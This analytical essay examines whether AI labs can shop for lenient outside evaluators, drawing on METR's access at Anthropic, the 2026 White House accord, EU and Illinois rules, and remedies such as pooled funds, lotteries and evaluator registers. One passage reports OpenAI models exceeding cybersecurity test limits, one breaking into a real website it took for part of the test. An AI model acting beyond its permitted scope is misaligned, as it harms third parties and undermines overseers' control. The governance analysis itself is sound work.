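In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they may publish their conclusions without a company veto, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Five days after the announcement, METR published another critical review. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because the models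 were not yet capable enough. It also wrote that examples withheld from the public version had made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That sentence shows how much a redaction can hide, and that Anthropic did not stop METR from telling readers about it. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes experts who doubt that redactions will stay within these limits. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited AI companies, worries that evaluators who work and drink with a lab's staff will find it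 harder to criticise them. But he also thinks that evaluators mainly need access to people, which they can hardly get without spending time with them.

The way two labs treated METR is limited evidence of how labs treat evaluators in general. METR's reputation makes it hard to drop, and a smaller evaluator might fare worse. A lab can also drop an evaluator by not inviting it back, which leaves no public record. If evaluators tone down their reports to avoid this, there will be no retaliation to observe.

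A lab may also restrict access for reasons unrelated to criticism. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two evaluators, UK AISI and the company Irregular. UK AISI had given the models internet access deliberately, and Irregular had done so by mistake. At Irregular, a model broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the test. OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside testing, including requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

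If OpenAI tightens its rules as a result, evaluators will lose some freedom soon after a summer of embarrassing findings about its models. OpenAI would have a sound security reason, but someone who knew only the dates might suspect revenge. As with a change of auditor, outsiders cannot infer the motive from the timing alone. The evidence of retaliation would be stronger if a lab restricted its critics but let friendlier evaluators keep the same risky access.

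### Auditors by 31 December

Labs will soon have less freedom to go without an outside assessor. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls to monitor its most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether they work. A committee of independent directors should receive the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, but President Trump called it morally binding. He also said that AI companies should police themselves.

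In early December the companies agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. With only four weeks to hire someone, a lab will probably choose an evaluator it already knows.

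Neither Mascellino nor Stan reports that the accord sets a test for an auditor's independence or bars a lab from choosing and paying its own auditor. Having the auditor report to independent directors may help, but audit committees did not end managers' influence over financial auditors.

Some auditors want stricter rules for themselves. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the AI auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Both auditors work for firms that could win business under such rules, but the low bids of US accounting firms in the 1980s showed that undercutting is a real danger.

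The EU's code of practice is more detailed about access. Companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks, and give them adequate time, information, computing power and access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. The companies must not store or analyse the tests without the evaluators' permission. But a company is exempt if it has shown that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could reward a lab for offering terms that good evaluators refuse, unless regulators look closely at what counts as reasonable.

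An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of advanced AI to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois is the first US state to require this. By the time the requirement takes effect, the companies that signed the accord should have had an external auditor for at least a year, and may well want to keep the same one.

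## What the precedents imply for AI labs

AI labs choose their outside evaluators, decide what those evaluators can see and often pay them. Companies with similar control over auditors, rating agencies and medical journals received more favourable verdicts than they deserved. This suggests a lab that gets a bad finding may give the evaluator less access next time, or turn to a weaker one.

AI labs pay their outside evaluators, except for those such as METR that refuse payment. There is good evidence that commercial pressure distorts independent assessment in other industries, most clearly from the reform in Gujarat. However, the evidence from US audits can't show how common audit shopping is, and drug companies rarely needed to find a lenient journal.

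An AI lab has reason to shop for a favorable evaluation only if it gains from a milder verdict and the people who read the verdict won't notice how the lab got it. To do so, it must also be able to find a weaker evaluator or restrict a strict one.

### What would make shopping easy

AI evaluators have few agreed standards. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, compares the field to the Wild West because no firm standard defines sufficient testing. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs another evaluation company, says she always has to help clients define what a good result would be. Both were talking mainly about AI products that businesses use, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models also lack generally accepted audit criteria. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model of ratings, issuers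 benefit from shopping when honest assessors disagree, and evaluators without common criteria can easily disagree. A client who helps define a good result can also influence the verdict before testing begins.

Brown says that clients can't tell which evaluators are able to do the work, and Fathom says that a large company usually calls one of a few well-known names. People who only read the finished report know even less. Lerner and Tirole's argument that a lenient certifier persuades nobody offers little reassurance here, because readers may not be able to tell which certifiers are lenient.

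Brundage and colleagues estimate that the nonprofits and government institutes that test frontier models employ only a few hundred people for this work, including 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. A lab that drops a specialist evaluator may therefore be unable to replace it. But evaluators also have few labs to work for. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An evaluator whose only income came equally from the six companies that signed the White House accord would get about 17% from each.

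An evaluator that takes no fees still depends on the lab for access, and Brundage and colleagues share the concern that this may discourage critical reports. By restricting access, a lab can also get a milder verdict from an evaluator that never gives in to pressure. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with limited access are more likely to miss dangerous capabilities. Suppose an evaluator has an 80% chance of finding one if it gets a month with a version of the model without safeguards, but only 40% if it gets a week with the ordinary version. Restricting access then raises the lab's chance of a clean report from 20% to 60%. To get about the same chance by shopping, the lab would have to consult four independent evaluators with full access and publish only the best result.

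A lab can also justify restricting an evaluator's access more easily than dismissing the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues give several good reasons for restricting access. An evaluator who sees certain technical data can work out a model's size and design, and one who tests several labs' models may carry know-how from one lab to another. Supervising outsiders takes staff time, and long tests can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think labs could manage most of these problems with safeguards that other industries already use. They add that evaluators with too little time may overstate a danger because they can't rerun their tests, so limited access doesn't always favour the lab.

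### Why a lab might want a strict evaluator

If an evaluator takes no fees, a company can't threaten to withhold them. The evaluator relies instead on support from donors and governments and on public trust, and critical findings can help it gain both. METR's published criticism of Anthropic probably makes its agreement with Anthropic's main conclusion more convincing. A lab with a sceptical audience may therefore prefer a strict evaluator, as a drug company may prefer a strict journal.

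Alarming results can also be good publicity. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, argues that evidence of a dangerous ability also suggests that a model is powerful. Journalists like such findings, and a lab can promote them by choosing whom to give access and which results to feature. Labs may then favour evaluators who produce dramatic results. Financial auditing has no equivalent, because no company would advertise a going-concern opinion.

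Labs have more reason to shop for lenient evaluations of their safeguards, security and internal practices than of what their models can do. A finding that a model can break into computers may lead customers to conclude that it is also good at programming, whereas a lab gains nothing from a finding that its staff overlooked warnings about the model. But even a finding about a model's abilities may be unwelcome if it delays a release or forces the lab to add expensive safeguards.

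Leicht also observed that no government then required a model to pass particular tests before release. A lab has little reason to shop for a verdict that has no consequences, so the labs' past treatment of evaluators is a weak guide to how they will act under the accord and the new state laws. The rating agencies' long record before the financial crisis was a weak guide for a similar reason.

### Whether evaluators are already captured

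Some critics think that labs don't need to shop for evaluators because the evaluators already favor them. These critics point out that evaluators depend on labs for access, employ former lab staff and advertise the labs as partners. Some critics also object to outside testing itself, because it lets a lab proceed until someone else proves that its model is dangerous. They think the lab should have to prove that the model is safe.

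Leicht is less hostile to evaluators but shares some of these worries. Many well-known evaluators have the same funders as organisations that campaign for compulsory testing, so opponents can accuse the campaigners of seeking work for their allies. And if evaluators keep publishing worrying results that never affect a release, people may get used to ignoring such results.

Defenders reply that few people understand these models well enough to test them, and many of those few have worked at a lab. Financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. A former job or a shared friend makes similar opinions more likely, but it doesn't show that anyone softened a finding. Defenders add that a law requiring audits would achieve little unless competent auditors already existed.

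METR's critical reports are good evidence that it doesn't simply repeat what labs want to hear, but weaker evidence that evaluators and labs don't share blind spots. The heart-drug researchers in Holman and Bruner's account sincerely agreed with the companies that funded them. A useful test would be to give the same evidence to qualified people with no ties to the industry and see whether they reached the same conclusions. The objection about who should bear the burden of proof is a legal one, and even a perfectly independent evaluator couldn't answer it.

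### Standard contracts and conflict rules

Labs now negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that would guarantee every evaluator a minimum of access, independence and freedom to report. A lab could then no longer choose the evaluator that asked for the least. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from greater demand for audits. But standard terms would limit the concessions evaluators could make to win a client.

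Clients shop for contract terms, and S&P lost work over them in 2010. There is less evidence that standard terms solve the problem. Brundage and colleagues cite research suggesting that client-paid audits may improve when the terms are public and auditors follow industry standards. Even with standard terms, a lab could choose an evaluator whose methods rarely find problems.

Their conflict rules resemble those for financial auditors. The person leading an audit should own no shares in the lab, and other team members should disclose any they own. An audit firm should avoid relying heavily on one client and should keep consulting separate from auditing. People who move between labs and auditors, in either direction, should go through a waiting period first. Because experts are scarce, a recent lab employee could still do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction.

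The evidence for such rules is modest. Opinion shopping by troubled companies fell only temporarily after Sarbanes-Oxley, and in Moore and colleagues' experiments even advisers who were paid a fixed fee were biased. The rules would remove some obvious temptations, but an evaluator who hopes the lab will hire them again next year would still be tempted to please it.

METR, SecureBio, RAND and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum has turned some of these ideas into a standard called AEF-1, which bars payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators must also be free to choose their own methods. SecureBio conducts all its model assessments under principles that go further than AEF-1.

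AEF-1 also requires "sufficient technical access", which a lab and an evaluator might interpret very differently. Charnock and colleagues define access more precisely, in three levels. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, they also see some of the model's internal workings, and at the highest, they have full access and can retrain it. If every report stated the level, readers would notice when a lab moved from the middle to the lowest.

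If a forum of evaluators sets a standard, a lab can avoid it by hiring an evaluator outside the forum. Evaluators could jointly refuse to test models without adequate access, as leading medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials, but they have less bargaining power than the journals. A drug company needs a respected journal to reach doctors, whereas a lab can release a model without any outside test unless a law or its own promise requires one.

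### Who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways to avoid having labs pay their own auditors. Insurers could pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Businesses that use AI in sensitive work could pay, or a regulator or industry body could collect the money and distribute it. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these options because they found little evidence on how well any of them works, but they wanted progress on alternatives to lab payment by the end of 2026.

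Insurers seem to have a reason to support a strict evaluator, but only if they cover the harm in question. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that insurance is difficult to arrange when one failure could cause losses around the world at once. An insurer might also accept a lenient audit to win a lab's business, as rating agencies loosened their standards to win deals.

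Koivula and Tlaie prefer a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate evaluators after a set period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

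This proposal resembles the Gujarat reform in combining pooled money with outside selection, so it has better evidence behind it than most. The experiment on social audits suggests that selection matters more than payment, so a fund that paid evaluators but let labs choose them might achieve little. The evidence for rotation is weaker, at least among auditors in Italy.

The fund would also depend on the companies it was meant to check. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, should set it up. The forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves labs considerable discretion. The fund may also have too little money to compete for staff. Anthropic plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture, four times the largest contribution Koivula and Tlaie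 suggest.

Drawing evaluators by lot would prevent labs and fund managers from choosing a lenient one. But a lottery makes no difference if only one organisation can test a particular biological risk. With two, a lab that would have chosen the more lenient one still has a 50% chance of getting it. As in finance, a new evaluator needs time to learn the lab's systems, so assignments would probably have to last several years.

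Repeat checks, another part of the Gujarat reform, may suit AI well. A second evaluator can rerun a sample of tests on the same version of a model much more cheaply than a second auditor can re-examine a company's books. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the evaluators would have to compare results over many attempts. Reruns are less useful for judging whether a lab manages its risks competently, because careful evaluators may disagree about that.

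Neither a fund nor a lottery would work if labs could refuse to admit the evaluator. Plants in Gujarat had to accept the auditor they were assigned, and labs would similarly have to admit the evaluator and provide a minimum level of access.

### Licensed auditors and vigilant incentives

Governments could also license private auditors and require every lab to hire one. In this system, sometimes called a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and the auditors compete to find good ways of checking whether labs meet them. Labs could still shop for a lenient auditor among those licensed, so the government would have to monitor the auditors too. The results from China suggest that it would need to carry out inspections, not just announce them. Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation.

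Such a government may not be able to tell careful auditors from careless ones in advance. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models how the government should pay them. In the model, careful auditing costs more and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while careless auditing catches none. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before deciding how safely to behave.

Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch does not keep them careful. Suppose careful auditing costs one unit more than careless auditing and the bounty is 1.2 units. Companies that face a careful auditor behave safely, so that auditor catches nobody and loses one unit, while a careless auditor breaks even. Auditors therefore learn to be careless, and companies become unsafe again.

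Under what Bova calls vigilant incentives, the government pays every auditor 1.2 units but takes the money back if an auditor misses an unsafe company. A careful auditor deters its client from unsafe behaviour, keeps the payment and ends up 0.2 units ahead, while a careless one loses the payment and ends up with nothing.

This payment scheme works less well if companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does. Even a careful auditor then misses many violations and often has to return the money, so careful auditing no longer pays. A larger payment would fix this, but it would also bring strict auditing to low-risk projects and slow them down unnecessarily. Bova still finds that, when the government is unsure how large the risks are, private auditors paid this way balance safety against needless delay better than direct regulation does.

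The model tests whether auditors will invest in good methods, but it leaves out shopping because companies in it can't pick a careless auditor. It also assumes 50 AI companies, and the benefits are weaker with ten. Above all, the government must find out which unsafe companies the auditors missed. In Gujarat, the repeat measurements supplied this information. With a rare AI disaster, the government might learn of the auditors' failure only when it was too late, much as investors learned that many AAA ratings were unsound only in the financial crisis.

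### Testing by governments

A government institute doesn't need a lab's fees, and a law could give it access without the lab's consent. But the institute depends on politicians, who may want the country's AI companies to succeed or to avoid bad news themselves.

The US testing centre shows how this could become a problem. In October 2026 the Trump administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to the centre's trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department, to which it belongs.

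ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director. It had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither news report gives an example of an altered finding, and poor coordination is a plausible reason for the move. But since the centre no longer publishes its reports, outsiders can't check whether findings have been altered. OpenAI has asked for more money and support for the centre, which is some evidence against the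 view that labs simply want to avoid government testing.

The PCAOB has a similar weakness because it depends on the SEC. Moving an assessor into government replaces commercial pressure with political pressure. Fixed terms for directors, a secure budget and a duty to publish would help, though a future government could remove these protections.

Having several governments test the same model would offer more protection, because a lab or politician would have to influence all of them to hide a bad result. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes a group of nine countries and the European Union that are developing common methods. It also calls outside evaluators crucial, so the group's members don't seem to expect government testing to replace private evaluators.

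### Naming every evaluator a lab approaches

Sangiorgi and Spatt's model of credit ratings suggests a simpler remedy. Labs would still choose their evaluators, but they would have to disclose every evaluator they had approached about an AI model, the terms they offered and which tests went ahead. The EU has a similar rule for preliminary credit ratings, although the evidence of its effect is mixed.

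Current reports contain little of this information. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 2023 to early 2025, some by labs and some by outside evaluators. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 0.15 for explaining how evaluators were selected and paid, because 17 contained nothing on the subject. Some evaluators have since become more open, as METR's 2026 reports show.

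Like a trial register, a register of evaluators should rely on facts that outsiders can check. Before testing begins, the lab and the evaluator could record the date, the questions and the agreed access. If the work stopped early, each could add its own explanation. This rule would prevent evaluators from promising, as METR did, not to reveal when a company had withdrawn. Labs could still sound out evaluators informally, and a security-sensitive test might need an entry that only a regulator could read.

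### Signs of shopping

Even without a register, outsiders can look for changes in how a lab treats its evaluators. Each change could have an innocent explanation, so they also need to consider the circumstances.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would point to shopping |
|---|---|---|
| The lab drops an evaluator after a critical report | The contract ended, or the evaluator had a security lapse | Friendlier evaluators with similar lapses keep their access |
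| The scope becomes narrower | Another evaluator covers the missing topic | The missing topic produced the last bad finding |
| Testing time becomes shorter | The release schedule is tight | The lab's own testers keep their usual time |
| The lab doesn't name its evaluator | The work is sensitive, or the evaluator wants privacy | The lab named its evaluators until one criticised it |
| A new evaluator starts just before release | The first had too few staff | The first had already shared a critical draft |
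| An expected report never appears | The evaluator ran out of time | The evaluator finished but may not publish |
| The evaluator also advises the lab | It already knows the lab's systems | It is reviewing safeguards that it helped to design |

A narrow scope can mislead readers even when the evaluator does everything it agreed to do. Desai gives the example of a firm that tests a few safety controls and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as approval of the whole system, although the test never covered the most serious risks.

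There are probably too few labs for statistics to settle whether they shop for evaluators. Lennox had 828 auditor dismissals to study in the US. Suppose six labs each work with five evaluators, and half of these 30 relationships produce a critical report in a given year. If labs normally drop 10% of their evaluators but 20% after criticism, they will drop about three of the critical ones and one or two of the others. Criticism would have doubled the risk of being dropped, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

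Researchers will therefore have to rely more on records of individual cases, such as drafts, requests for access and messages about why an evaluation ended. For Enron, S&P and Study 329, such records became public only through investigations and lawsuits. AI evaluators could make their records available sooner by insisting on the right to keep their correspondence and show it to a regulator.
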